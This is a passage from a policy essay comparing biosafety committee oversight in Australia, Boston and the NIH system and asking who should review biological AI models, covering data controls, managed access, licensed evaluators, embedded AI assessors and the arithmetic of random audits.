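There is little published criticism of the Australian committees. This may mean they work well, but nobody seems to have tested them as Edward Hammond tested the American ones. The official record does not show how well they work either, because inspectors mainly check buildings, working practices and licence conditions. OGTR can review how well a committee's systems work, but the three practice reviews it completed in 2024–25 examined whether organisations were ready to carry out licensed projects. The annual report does not show how often a committee wrongly classed an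 experiment as low-risk.

OGTR audited the University of Adelaide and praised its new training programme and extra resources. It promised to keep monitoring the university until the "culture shift" was embedded. The published summary does not describe what had been wrong with the old culture. A second audit, of Monash University, was still under way in June 2025.

The law also sets no minimum number of inspections. A 2006 review, which appears in the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Statutory Review of the Gene Technology Act 2000* (2022), considered a submission proposing that inspectors check licence holders every three years. The reviewers preferred to let the Regulator decide how often to inspect, partly because the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already examined the Regulator's work and recommended publishing more about it so that outsiders could spot gaps. ANAO's *Regulation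 by the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator* describes that audit, which covered the handling of applications and the inspections.

The 2006 reviewers found that a committee required by the Act to advise the Regulator on the community's concerns had had no members since October 2004, because ministers were slow to make new appointments. This kind of failure would have been familiar to Hammond. Statutory backing did not guarantee a working committee, although this was a national advisory body and not one of the committees that review experiments.

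The law has also left some conflicts of interest in place. Life Sciences Queensland's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* has served outside organisations since 2006, so some Australian applicants can choose their reviewer, as American clinics do. This matters less for licensed work, because the Regulator makes a second decision. The government is also considering whether to recover the Regulator's costs from regulated organisations. They would then be paying their overseer but, unlike a commercial committee's clients, could not switch to another.

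The government is now preparing the first major changes to the Act and, like NIH, wants to spend less time on familiar work. Under the proposals in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026), some field trials and clinical trials that now need a licence would need only a permit with standard conditions. Committees would still assess most of the low-risk laboratory work they assess today. Imports of modified grain for processing and sales of some animal vaccines would need only advance notice to the Regulator, with no committee review, because other agencies already control the main risks.

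The proposed reform would also strengthen enforcement by giving the Regulator a new power to demand relevant information and documents, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The department (2026) reports that most of the 50 submissions on the regulations supported the main elements, though some objected to the 12-month timetable for starting the new system. In mid-2026 the department was still drafting the bill, which ministers must endorse before it goes to Parliament.

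### Boston and Cambridge

Boston and Cambridge have added local requirements to NIH's system without any change in federal law. Both require anyone doing recombinant DNA research to have a biosafety committee, with or without NIH money, and both have a city committee that can review proposed research. Cambridge's rules grew out of the 1976 hearing. Boston passed its first ordinance in 1981 (Muchohi 2019, *BPHC Revised Guidelines Biological Laboratory Regulations*), and a dispute over one building strongly influenced its current rules.

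In 2003 Boston University won a grant for the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, where scientists now study Ebola and other dangerous viruses. Many residents objected to a BSL-4 laboratory in a crowded neighbourhood. In 2004 three people at the university caught tularaemia from a strain they had thought was harmless. The public did not hear about the infections until January 2005, about two months after the university told health officials, according to The Scientist's *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny*. Critics suspected the authorities, including local public officials, of withholding the news until the public hearings on the new laboratory were over.

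Boston adopted broader rules in September 2006. While officials were still revising the draft in response to feedback, Miller reported in *Boston to regulate research* that the city would approve the appointment of community representatives to biosafety committees. The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019) are the 2006 rules as amended that January. Every laboratory working at BSL-3 or BSL-4, or with recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above, now needs an annual permit from the commission, the city's health authority. Boston banned genetic engineering of BSL-4 agents until 2019 but now allows it after a rigorous review.

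Boston University's *Appendix O* sets out what the city expects of the university's own committee. The committee must include at least two community members and report to a senior official. Each year it must also send the commission its minutes and hold a public meeting. The commission could tell from the minutes if the committee had stopped meeting, which an NIH roster would not show.

BSL-3 and BSL-4 research also needs approval from the city's biosafety committee, Undark reports. The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety* page calls that committee an "advisory group", so the commission itself probably makes the final decision. The commission also required the university to give the city council at least 30 days' notice before starting a BSL-4 project. The council can use that time to raise concerns, but by 2022 it had never done so.

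Kate Mellouk, who ran research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the reviews can slow research and frustrate scientists. She said the local rules "don't necessarily provide any additional safety" for the public, the environment or employees. Leon Bethune of the commission replied that it was working to streamline approvals. He argued that the commission's presence and more frequent inspections give an "assurance that federal oversight alone cannot provide".

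Neither Mellouk nor Bethune gave figures. Their disagreement would be easier to settle if the commission published how many projects it had changed or refused, and how long each approval took. The council's silence fits Mellouk's view that the extra layer is redundant, but it may also be that the university prepares its proposals more carefully because it knows outsiders will read them. Bethune's claim about inspections is the stronger part of his reply, since NIH does not routinely inspect laboratories. Assurance may also be worth having, apart from any gain in safety, in a neighbourhood that did not want the laboratory.

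In October 2022, an NIH official said that Boston University should have consulted the agency before altering the COVID-19 virus in a set of experiments. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the university replied that its own committee and the city's commission had both approved the work, and that outside researchers called the federal guidance vague. Because of the city's review, a public body outside the university had examined the experiments before they began, even though the federal funder had not.

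Boston University's committee worked under public oversight, but its chair's "primary goal" was still to facilitate research and investigators' projects, according to *IBC Meeting September 2010 Meeting Minutes* (2010). The same minutes record that only 8 of the 14 applications from the previous month's meeting had been approved so far, so the committee was evidently not approving everything automatically. Members also discussed how to get more people to the annual public meeting, which they had advertised in the Boston Herald. One suggestion was to hold it after working hours.

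Cambridge trains residents who are preparing to join institutional committees. Sam Lipson, who chaired the city's biosafety committee, told Undark about meeting two people behind flyers that wrongly warned of bioweapons research near MIT. He explained the city's rules and invited them to serve on a committee. They declined, and he never heard from them again. Lipson saw this as proof that openness calms people. It may be, but it is not evidence of whether the laboratories are safer.

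### Checked and unchecked delegation

Several American failures look less like results of delegation once we see how the other systems handle them.

| Problem in the NIH system | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| A committee exists only on paper | The organisation needs a working committee to stay accredited | The committee must send in minutes and hold a public meeting every year |
| Private laboratories can stay outside the rules | The Act covers them | The city's rules cover them |
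| The institution approves its own dangerous work | The Regulator licenses riskier projects | The city also reviews BSL-3 and BSL-4 projects |
| Researchers do not submit an experiment | Inspectors may discover it | Inspectors may discover it |

Utah State University claimed 48 approvals from a committee that had not yet met. An Australian university would find this harder to do, because the committee must assess each low-risk project in writing and auditors can examine the documents. It could still happen, because the Regulator visits few laboratories and depends on organisations to notify it. All three systems are weakest on the last row of the table, because a researcher who wrongly treats an experiment as exempt may never be inspected.

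When Hammond checked leading biotechnology companies, the only two registered ones that answered him were both in Cambridge, which hints that local law makes a difference. But two companies are weak evidence, and answering a letter doesn't show that a company reviews experiments well.

These comparisons are not controlled. Australia has a few hundred accredited organisations, while the United States has well over a thousand committees, and the mix of research differs. Boston's universities are rich and have had critics watching them for decades, so their committees might be good even without the city's rules. Comparing Australian committees before and after the Act took effect in 2001 would be most useful, but nobody appears to have done so.

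Counting accidents would not settle the matter either. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* notes that few countries require laboratories to report infections. It lists formal reporting systems in Canada, Britain and several EU countries, and for select agents in the United States, but does not mention Australia. Violation counts are just as hard to compare. Australia found 87 problems in certified facilities, more than NIH has published for its committees, largely because Australia sent inspectors. If the Regulator doubled its inspections, it would probably find more problems even if the laboratories had become safer.

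## Who would review biological AI models

Inspectors in Australia and Boston can check genetic engineering because it happens in laboratories they can visit, but developing a biological AI model may not involve a laboratory. Suppose a university group trains a model on virus genomes to design better carriers for gene therapy. The group needs data and rented computers, and it can then post the model online for anyone to download. No federal biosafety or dual-use policy requires anyone outside the group to approve this.

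### What a review would decide

A reviewer could intervene in the group's project at four points.

| Decision | Choices |
|---|---|
| What data to train on | Use everything available, or leave out data on the most dangerous pathogens |
| Whether to release the model | Publish the weights, let people use the model only through the developer's website, or keep it private |
| Who may use it | Anyone, scientists whose identity somebody has checked, or approved projects only |
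| What safeguards to add | Screen requests and results, refuse some of them, or attach a signed record to each design |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, people can download, modify and run the model without oversight from any company, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The developer then has no control over who uses the model or whether its safeguards stay in place, and can't recall the weights if somebody later discovers a danger. A review therefore has to come before release to be of much use.

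Some proposals start with the data. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) asked for security controls on a narrow set of biological data, an idea that more than 100 researchers had endorsed at a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that scientists already accept limits on access to medical records. Pannu also suggested that if developers create a general model for designing working viruses, they might have to keep its code and weights private.

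Other proposals focus on users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, sorts tools by risk. Anyone could use a very low-risk tool, such as one that predicts how proteins interact. Users of a high-risk tool might have to document each project and show that their institution oversees it. NTI has also suggested piloting the safeguards in the table's last row.

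A reviewer would need to know which abilities are dangerous, but Pannu told Congress that experts had no comprehensive agreement on this and no agreed tests. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report published in December, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose "if-then" rules that would set in advance how policymakers should respond if a tool acquires a particular hazardous ability. They found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in this way.

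### The models in late 2026

Biological AI models do different jobs. Some predict the shape of a protein, others learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and others predict how a cell will respond to a change. Two prominent examples in the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* are AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models sequences on the scale of whole genomes.

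By December 2025, scientists had also built working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, from complete genomes generated by AI. Bacteriophages do not make people ill, but in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argued that because AI can produce new viruses, several layers of defence were needed before AI-enabled weapons became "demonstrably effective".

These models are hard to review mainly because many of them are general-purpose. According to Pannu, a model that can design a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. It would be hard to forbid the dangerous use without losing the medical one, and the university group with the gene therapy model might not have considered the dangerous use.

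The designs that models produce do not always work, so scientists have to test them in a laboratory. The Belfer Center report lists laboratories, trained staff and DNA suppliers among the remaining barriers to misuse, but describes these barriers as weakening. Biological models used to be tools for experts, but general AI agents are making them easier for non-experts to operate. Pannu reported that developers nevertheless often released more capable models without basic safety assessments.

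### How the committees' task grew from accidents to misuse

The government has asked biosafety committees to take on a new kind of danger before. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) recommended making the committees "the first review tier" for experiments that terrorists or armies might exploit, such as making a microbe resistant to a vaccine. Until then the committees had mostly asked whether a laboratory could contain what it made, but containment is little help if the danger lies in the published results.

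Emmett Barkley, a panel member who had attended Asilomar, told Field that the panel chose the committees because they see research at its earliest stage, when scientists should start thinking about misuse. He also cited the safe growth of recombinant DNA research. But that record is little evidence of how well the committees would catch misuse, because they had not been looking for it.

Hammond objected that failing committees should not get new duties, and some scientists agreed. Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist at the University of California at Davis, said the committees would first have to stop acting as "a rubber stamp". Ronald Atlas, another member of the panel, conceded that some committees had been lax but wanted to fix them, and thought a bigger role might persuade universities to take them seriously.

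The federal government followed with policies on dual-use research in 2012 and 2014, and with guidance in 2017 on reviewing work that could make pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic. According to COGR, an association of research universities, institutions had to name an entity to review dual-use research, which could be their biosafety committee. In comments on a proposed revision, MITRE (2023), a non-profit that advises the government, warned that institutions' expertise in identifying such research varied widely.

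The revision, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), was the first of these policies to address AI models in any depth. It encouraged institutions to review computer-only research that could produce a model "directly enabling the design" of a dangerous new agent, whoever paid for the work. The reviewers would decide whether the research should go ahead and, if necessary, plan how to share its results and data. They would have made several of the decisions in the first table, but only at institutions that volunteered.

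The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society.

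| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-only research | Institutions encouraged to review models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent | Not prohibited unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern"; a White House group will monitor AI in biology |
| Reviewer at the institution | At least five people: a special committee, the biosafety committee or an outside provider, which could be a company | At least five people with expertise in the life sciences; institutions encouraged to include biosafety committee members and local residents |
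| Conflicts of interest | Members step aside if they work on the project or have a direct financial interest in it | Members must have no conflict of interest with the research |
| Checks on projects that researchers consider harmless | Funding agencies can ask for more information | A federal body may audit up to 25 percent of these declarations each year |
| What the public can read | The institution's procedures, but not necessarily its minutes | A yearly report on the federal body's recommendations |

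The 2026 policy no longer encourages review of computer-only research. It applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. So the university group could train and publish its model without a review, but would need one if it sought federal money to build a potentially dangerous virus that the model had designed. This gives the government some control over what grant recipients build, but the policy doesn't cover someone who downloads the model and never applies for a grant.

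One reason for drawing the line there is that most computational biology is harmless, and another is that a design cannot infect anyone unless somebody builds it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration is also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission. But the White House group's stated task is to monitor advances, and the policy gives it no power to stop a model's release.

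For laboratory work, review still begins with the researcher, who must state in writing whether a proposal might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. If the answer is yes, the researcher and the institution's review entity assess the risks and benefits together. A single federal body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. This body may also audit negative answers, a power that NIH's oversight of biosafety committees has lacked, but the policy does not require any audits. A researcher or institution that gives a false answer can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

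The policy calls the federal body an "independent third-party review body", which could mislead readers who know the term from AI. It is set up by the agencies that fund the research, and its members include government officials. The policy lists more than a dozen fields that the body must cover, including cybersecurity and ethics but not AI.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review entities, so it is too early to judge how the policy works. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thought it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

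NIH says its draft biosafety policy applies to research "in laboratory settings", so it would not bring models before the committees either. Committees would see an AI-generated design when somebody wanted to build it. Such designs are harder to review than ordinary genetic engineering. Pannu explained that the current Guidelines assume the researcher chose each genetic change and can explain it, but a model may draw on anything in its training data. Pannu wanted NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert would review these designs.

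### The existing committee

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) would give biosafety committees an indirect part in deciding who may use a biological design tool. The company or laboratory hosting the tool would verify each user's identity and rely on the user's institution to vouch for them. Research institutions already vet their scientists through hiring, training and biosafety review, so the host would not have to infer a user's intentions from a few requests. Most designs are also useless until somebody tests them in a laboratory, and that usually requires a link to an institution. The host would still screen the tool's output and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

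The committee would be vouching for people and laboratories, which is fairly close to its present work, whereas judging the model itself would be a different job. NIH requires committee members to understand recombinant DNA technology, and the 2026 policy requires members of the new review entities to know the life sciences, but neither requires a member who could test an AI model. The 2024 policy let institutions add temporary members to a biosafety committee, and a university with a computer science department could probably find people able to do that testing.

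The committees may have enough work without reviewing models. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will lead more people, including hobbyists and those in poorly funded laboratories with little safety expertise, to attempt more ambitious experiments, which will create more opportunities for accidents. Advarra, which runs commercial committees, lists "institutional oversight" among its answers to AI's biological risks. It has an obvious interest in recommending oversight, and it advertises its committee services on the same web page.

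### The developer's own reviewers

If anyone reviews a biological model today, it is usually the developer. In 2024 an international group of developers signed Responsible AI x Biodesign, a voluntary statement that included commitments to evaluate safety and reduce risks. A company could assign the review to an internal board, and a university could assign it to a committee like the one the 2024 policy encouraged.

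Such a board could question the training data before the expensive part of the work began, and the people who built the model could show it how the model behaves. But the board would work for the organisation that wanted to release the model. The Belfer Center report makes this criticism of general AI companies and describes their voluntary safeguards as useful but inconsistent and vulnerable to competition. None of the recent proposals discussed here would leave the review of the riskiest biological models to their developers alone.

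### A licensed private evaluator

A third-party evaluator is someone other than the developer or the government who tests a model. The Belfer Center report proposes a market of government-licensed private auditors to enforce biological safeguards on frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. The government would define the safety outcomes, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would supply technical standards. The aim is to replace voluntary promises without slowing useful research too much. The recommendation does not specifically cover specialised biological models, though the same kind of licence could.

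The government is already setting up something similar for synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. These suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a screening system that NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get around their controls, whereas the previous framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances.

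An AI evaluator could face the same kind of test. NIST might, for example, give the evaluator a model with a known hazard and check whether the evaluator finds it. The DNA policy's design is promising but has no track record yet. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part depends on funding, and the rules do not cover private buyers.

### A government body

Pannu would give the central role to CAISI, which would define the narrow class of biological models that could endanger society and revise the definition at least every six months. CAISI would also develop tests for reviewers to use before a developer built a model and again before its release, and link the results to required precautions. Developers could proceed freely with models outside the class. Pannu argued that clear definitions would also help developers, who would know which projects needed caution.

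CAISI had already worked with leading AI companies to test whether their chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon, but as of December 2025, biological models had "not received the same treatment". In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the think tank CSIS likewise urges the government to fund NIST and CAISI to continue this work. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience earlier proposed a more modest role for the country's AI Safety Institute, which would periodically review research and consult experts to assess the risks of biological tools.

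A public body could apply the same standard to universities and companies without depending on either for fees. It would need enough staff who understood both biology and AI to keep up with new models, and legal authority over developers who preferred not to cooperate. Pannu asked Congress to authorize CAISI to define the class of dangerous models and to develop ways of testing them before development and before release. But developers might treat those tests as advice unless the law also required them to take part.

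### What outside evaluators of AI models can do now

The leading AI companies already let some outsiders examine their general-purpose models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

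The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. METR has unusually good access, but it is a private organisation working under an agreement with the company, whereas a bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor may therefore be free to report everything it finds within its scope but have no right to investigate a problem outside it.

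These arrangements are voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three arrangements appears to be designed for specialised biological models. The two companies' agreements concern their own systems, and Illinois's audit requirement applies to large developers of frontier AI, which presumably excludes a university group training a model on virus genomes. Evaluators could still detect some of the risk by testing whether a general model can operate a biological one for a user with little training. That would assess the general model's skill with the biological model, whose developers would still decide whether to publish its weights.

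## How far the comparison holds

The committees' record seems to count against letting private or institutional reviewers judge biological AI models. The case against it is an argument by analogy, with three premises:

1. Biosafety committees failed because of the way NIH delegated review to them.
2. Delegated review of biological AI models would work in much the same way.
3. Nothing else would make up for its weaknesses.

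Anyone who accepts all three should expect similar failures, such as reviewers who exist only on paper and approvals that nobody checks.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) come closest to making this argument in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, although they write more about training data than about the models. They credit NIH's approach with protecting academic freedom and limiting political interference. But they think that handing decisions to ethics boards and biosafety committees risks giving too much authority to people who are "insufficiently objective about the risks of research they oversee". They conclude that self-regulation from start to finish is probably inappropriate for AI trained on pathogen data, but they would let institutional or regional committees make routine decisions under a national board.

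*Know Your Scientist* takes nearly the opposite view, proposing that the hosts of biological design tools rely on institutions to vouch for their own scientists. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defend another kind of delegation, in which private auditors examine AI companies under public oversight. None of these authors sets out the three premises or tests them one by one against the committees' history, so the reasoning below goes further than theirs, and some of them might reject it.

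### Whether delegation caused the failures

A committee can fail to review research without anyone coming to harm. In 1987, GAO reported an "exemplary" safety record for recombinant DNA research, and much of the work had turned out to carry little risk. When asked about the effort their members spent on these reviews, given the risks, 87 percent of public-sector committee chairs and 82 percent of company chairs said it was "about right", while 3 percent and 7 percent thought it was too little. But some of the satisfied chairs led committees that had held no full meeting about such research for two years.

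Many committees did not do their job, but the record does not show that this harmed the public. How much such failures matter for AI depends on how dangerous the models are. If most are as harmless as mouse cells engineered to glow, a sham review would mainly waste money. Even Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The argument is strong only for the few models that could help someone make a dangerous virus, because one careless approval could have serious consequences.

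The cause of the failures is also open to dispute. *The Republic of Science Grants*, a draft article by Bloomfield, the law professor who led the work on pathogen data, blames the funder more than delegation itself. Scientists run NIH, and it depends on the cooperation of the universities it pays. He argues that such an agency tends to encourage self-regulation and to shield its grantees from outside control. He thinks NIH is good at choosing research and writing rules, but weak at enforcing those rules and at noticing when researchers have too much freedom. If he is right, a regulator could delegate the same work with better results, and Australia's system seems to fit that explanation.

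Ethics boards for human research offer another comparison. NIH developed an early form of group review in the 1950s for its own research hospital and extended it to its grantees in 1966. Congress wrote the system into law in 1974. Like biosafety committees, these boards are local and institutions choose their members, but they clearly affect research. Bloomfield cites a RAND survey in which more than 70 percent of NIH grantees had changed their most recent human study in response to a board's review. Almost one in five had abandoned or avoided a project because they expected to face a review.

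Delegated reviewers can therefore have an effect when a statute backs them. It is less clear whether they make research safer. The most common changes were to consent forms and procedures, and only 12 percent of the modifications altered a study's scientific design. Coast IRB approved a surgical gel that GAO had invented, under the same legal system.

Federal officials have also failed at reviews they kept for themselves. The Intercept (2021) described how NIH dealt with EcoHealth Alliance, the non-profit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Two NIH administrators at first seemed intent on enforcing a pause in funding for certain virus experiments. They demanded more information within 15 days and warned that they would withhold the next round of money until it arrived. But NIH staff adopted language that EcoHealth had written to govern its own work. A central reviewer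 can defer to the people it reviews, especially if they know the science better.

The first premise should therefore be narrower. Delegation probably contributed to the failures, but mainly because the agency that delegated the reviews also funded the work, rarely checked the reviewers and had no moderate penalty to impose. A government could delegate the review of AI models without repeating those choices.

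### How reviewing a model differs from reviewing a laboratory

Models should be easier to review than laboratory work in some respects. An inspector who visits a laboratory sees one day's work, often after giving notice, and cannot go back to observe last year's experiments. A model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so an auditor with a copy can repeat the first reviewer's tests and compare the results.

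Repeating a test is hard in practice. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often use unpublished prompts and settings, and that small differences in either can change the result. Developers have also updated models in the middle of an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions when their servers were busy. These problems mainly affect models that evaluators can reach only through a company's servers. A university group that trained a model on virus genomes could give the auditor an exact copy.

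An auditor who repeats the first reviewer's test exactly can confirm only the score, and will miss any danger that the test missed. More skilled or patient testers may also find worse behaviour than the first testers did. An auditor therefore needs the freedom to try new tests, much as a laboratory inspector should be able to open a freezer that is not on the tour.

There may also be fewer models to review than there are laboratory projects. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) proposed scrutinising only three groups:

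- models whose developers claim that they have a dangerous ability
- models trained on highly sensitive biological data
- models trained with more computing power than a threshold in the federal executive order on AI then in force

The scope is narrow enough that reviewers could spend weeks on a model, whereas a biosafety committee has many applications to review. But a developer could escape the first test by claiming nothing, just as a scientist can wrongly class an experiment as exempt. An auditor could check the other two tests against training records if the developer kept those records and had to hand them over.

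Other differences make reviewing AI models harder. A researcher must return to the biosafety committee before making a significant change to an approved experiment, but other people can change a published model without asking anyone, and its developer cannot recall it.

Evo 2, the model of whole genomes, performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Some of Bloomfield's collaborators on pathogen data then trained the published model further on viruses that infect humans. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this made it better at predicting the genetic sequences of other human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Better predictions are far from enough to produce a working weapon, but a reviewer who had tested only the published version would have underestimated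 what it could do after further training.

The people at risk are also different. A biosafety committee deals largely with accidents, and the first victim is likely to work in the laboratory. The biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson argued that this gives an institution some reason to be careful. A committee reviewing models would have to protect people it will never meet from misuse by someone it cannot identify, perhaps years later and in another country. The university that published the model may suffer nothing as a result.

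Few people can review biological AI models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI for safety had a few hundred full-time employees between them. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. These people cover every kind of AI risk, and only some of them know biology. The United States has well over a thousand biosafety committees, so if every institution had to form its own model review committee, there would be too few experts to staff them.

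Two weaknesses of biosafety committees would carry over almost unchanged to the review of AI models. Commercial committees depend on their clients, and AI evaluators similarly depend on developers for access to the next model, so evaluators may hesitate to publish bad news about the current one. A review tied to NIH grants would also miss developers who take no NIH money. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a significant amount of work on biological models happens outside government-supported institutions, and they want the same rules for everyone.

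The second premise therefore holds for only some designs. A campus committee that reviews its own university's models as a condition of a grant would closely resemble the existing system and have less expertise. A small number of specialised evaluators with legal access to the models would resemble it much less.

### What else might restrain developers

Even a weak reviewer may do little harm if developers have other reasons to be careful. Legal liability is one such reason, and it helped create the ethics boards. In 1964, the journal Science reported that researchers with NIH funding had injected elderly patients with cancer cells without their consent. According to Bloomfield, NIH faced outrage in Congress and possible liability, and its director, James Shannon, responded by extending group review to outside scientists with NIH grants.

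In that case, however, everyone knew who the patients and the researchers were. A person infected with an engineered virus might never learn that a model had helped to design it, or which model it was. The damage from a pandemic would also far exceed what a university or a start-up could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full risk.

Insurers could put a price on the risk before anything went wrong. GovAI wants insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards when deciding whom to support. But insurers need reliable information to tell careful developers from careless ones, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply it. Insurance could therefore reward good reviews but not easily replace them. Some insurers have also asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove the incentive.

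Concern for reputation sometimes leads institutions to disclose information without a legal duty to do so. After a long dispute with residents over its high-containment laboratory, Boston University posted all of its biosafety committee's minutes online, years before NIH required it. "We have no secrets," its head of research compliance told Undark. Most institutions, though, do not have neighbours who watch them so closely.

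A strong interest in safety has not always been enough. Few companies have more to lose from an accident than an aircraft manufacturer. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, eventually certified 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39 percent reported "undue pressure" from management in internal surveys, and 29 percent feared the consequences of raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited Boeing's power to certify critical systems.

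Commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record overall, and its regulator delegated work throughout much of that time. Boeing's problems seem to have arisen when the regulator delegated too much and lost track of what the company was doing. But the case still weakens the hope that reputation will restrain an AI developer under commercial pressure, since a crash is far easier to trace to a manufacturer than an outbreak is to a model.

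Companies and governments sometimes have their own reasons to restrict access to models. A company that keeps its best model's weights secret to protect its business can still add safeguards or withdraw the model later. A university group usually gains more by publishing its model's weights. Governments want to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists, but they may act late. Congress, for example, extended the select agent rules to the possession of dangerous pathogens only after the anthrax attacks.

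Finally, somebody else might stop a dangerous design that the model's reviewer missed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review article, recommends combining safeguards on models with checks on customers and on orders for synthetic DNA, so that safety does not depend on any single institution. The possibility of a later check is the best objection to the third premise, because a person who downloads an unreviewed model still needs DNA and a laboratory.

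These layers protect people best when they fail independently, but some would fail together. If the hosts of design tools relied on universities to vouch for their scientists, as *Know Your Scientist* proposes, a university with a sham biosafety committee would oversee its laboratories badly and also wrongly assure the hosts that its scientists were under proper oversight.

### What a random audit can catch

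The third premise also assumes that nobody would audit the reviewers. To see how much difference an audit would make, suppose an agency hands model reviews to 100 reviewers, 27 of whom do no real review, and each year rechecks the work of ten reviewers picked at random. The 27 comes from Edward Hammond's sample of 100 institutions, although the grants he could not match to minutes did not prove that those committees were idle.

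If 27 of 100 reviewers are shams and the agency checks ten of the 100 at random in a year, it has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one sham. The chance that all ten are genuine is 73/100 × 72/99 × 71/98, and so on for ten fractions, which comes to 3.6 percent. But any particular sham reviewer has only a 10 percent chance of being checked that year.

| Reviewers rechecked, out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one sham if there are 27 | Chance of finding at least one sham if there are 5 | Chance that a particular sham reviewer gets checked |
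|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 42% | 10% |
| 25 | More than 99.9% | 77% | 25% |
| 50 | More than 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

Ten checks are enough to discover that a system as bad as this one has a problem, but too few to measure its size. If the agency found three sham reviewers among the ten, the result would fit a system with 15 of them about as well as one with 50. Ten checks would also leave most of the shams in place, catching two or three on average and missing about 24. If the agency drew a new random sample every year, a sham reviewer would still have a 59 percent chance of going five years without a check.

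The figures also depend on the auditor recognising every sham. AlphaVax's memo recorded a committee meeting that never took place, and an auditor who read only the memo would have been satisfied. If auditors recognised a sham half the time, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of ten would fall from 96 to 77 percent. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. An auditor of model reviews should therefore repeat some of the tests rather than only read the report.

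The right sample size depends on the agency's goal. NIH has never published a reliable estimate of how many biosafety committees do real work, and even a few dozen random checks would help it make one. To catch most individual offenders within a year, an agency would have to check more than half of the reviewers.

Sanctions can partly make up for checking only a small sample of reviewers. If a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of being checked each year, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the reviewer saves by doing nothing. Clients of one commercial provider paid about $6,000 a year for a biosafety committee. A provider that took the fee and did no work would profit, on average, unless the penalty exceeded $60,000. If auditors recognised only half of the sham reviews they checked, the penalty would have to exceed $120,000.

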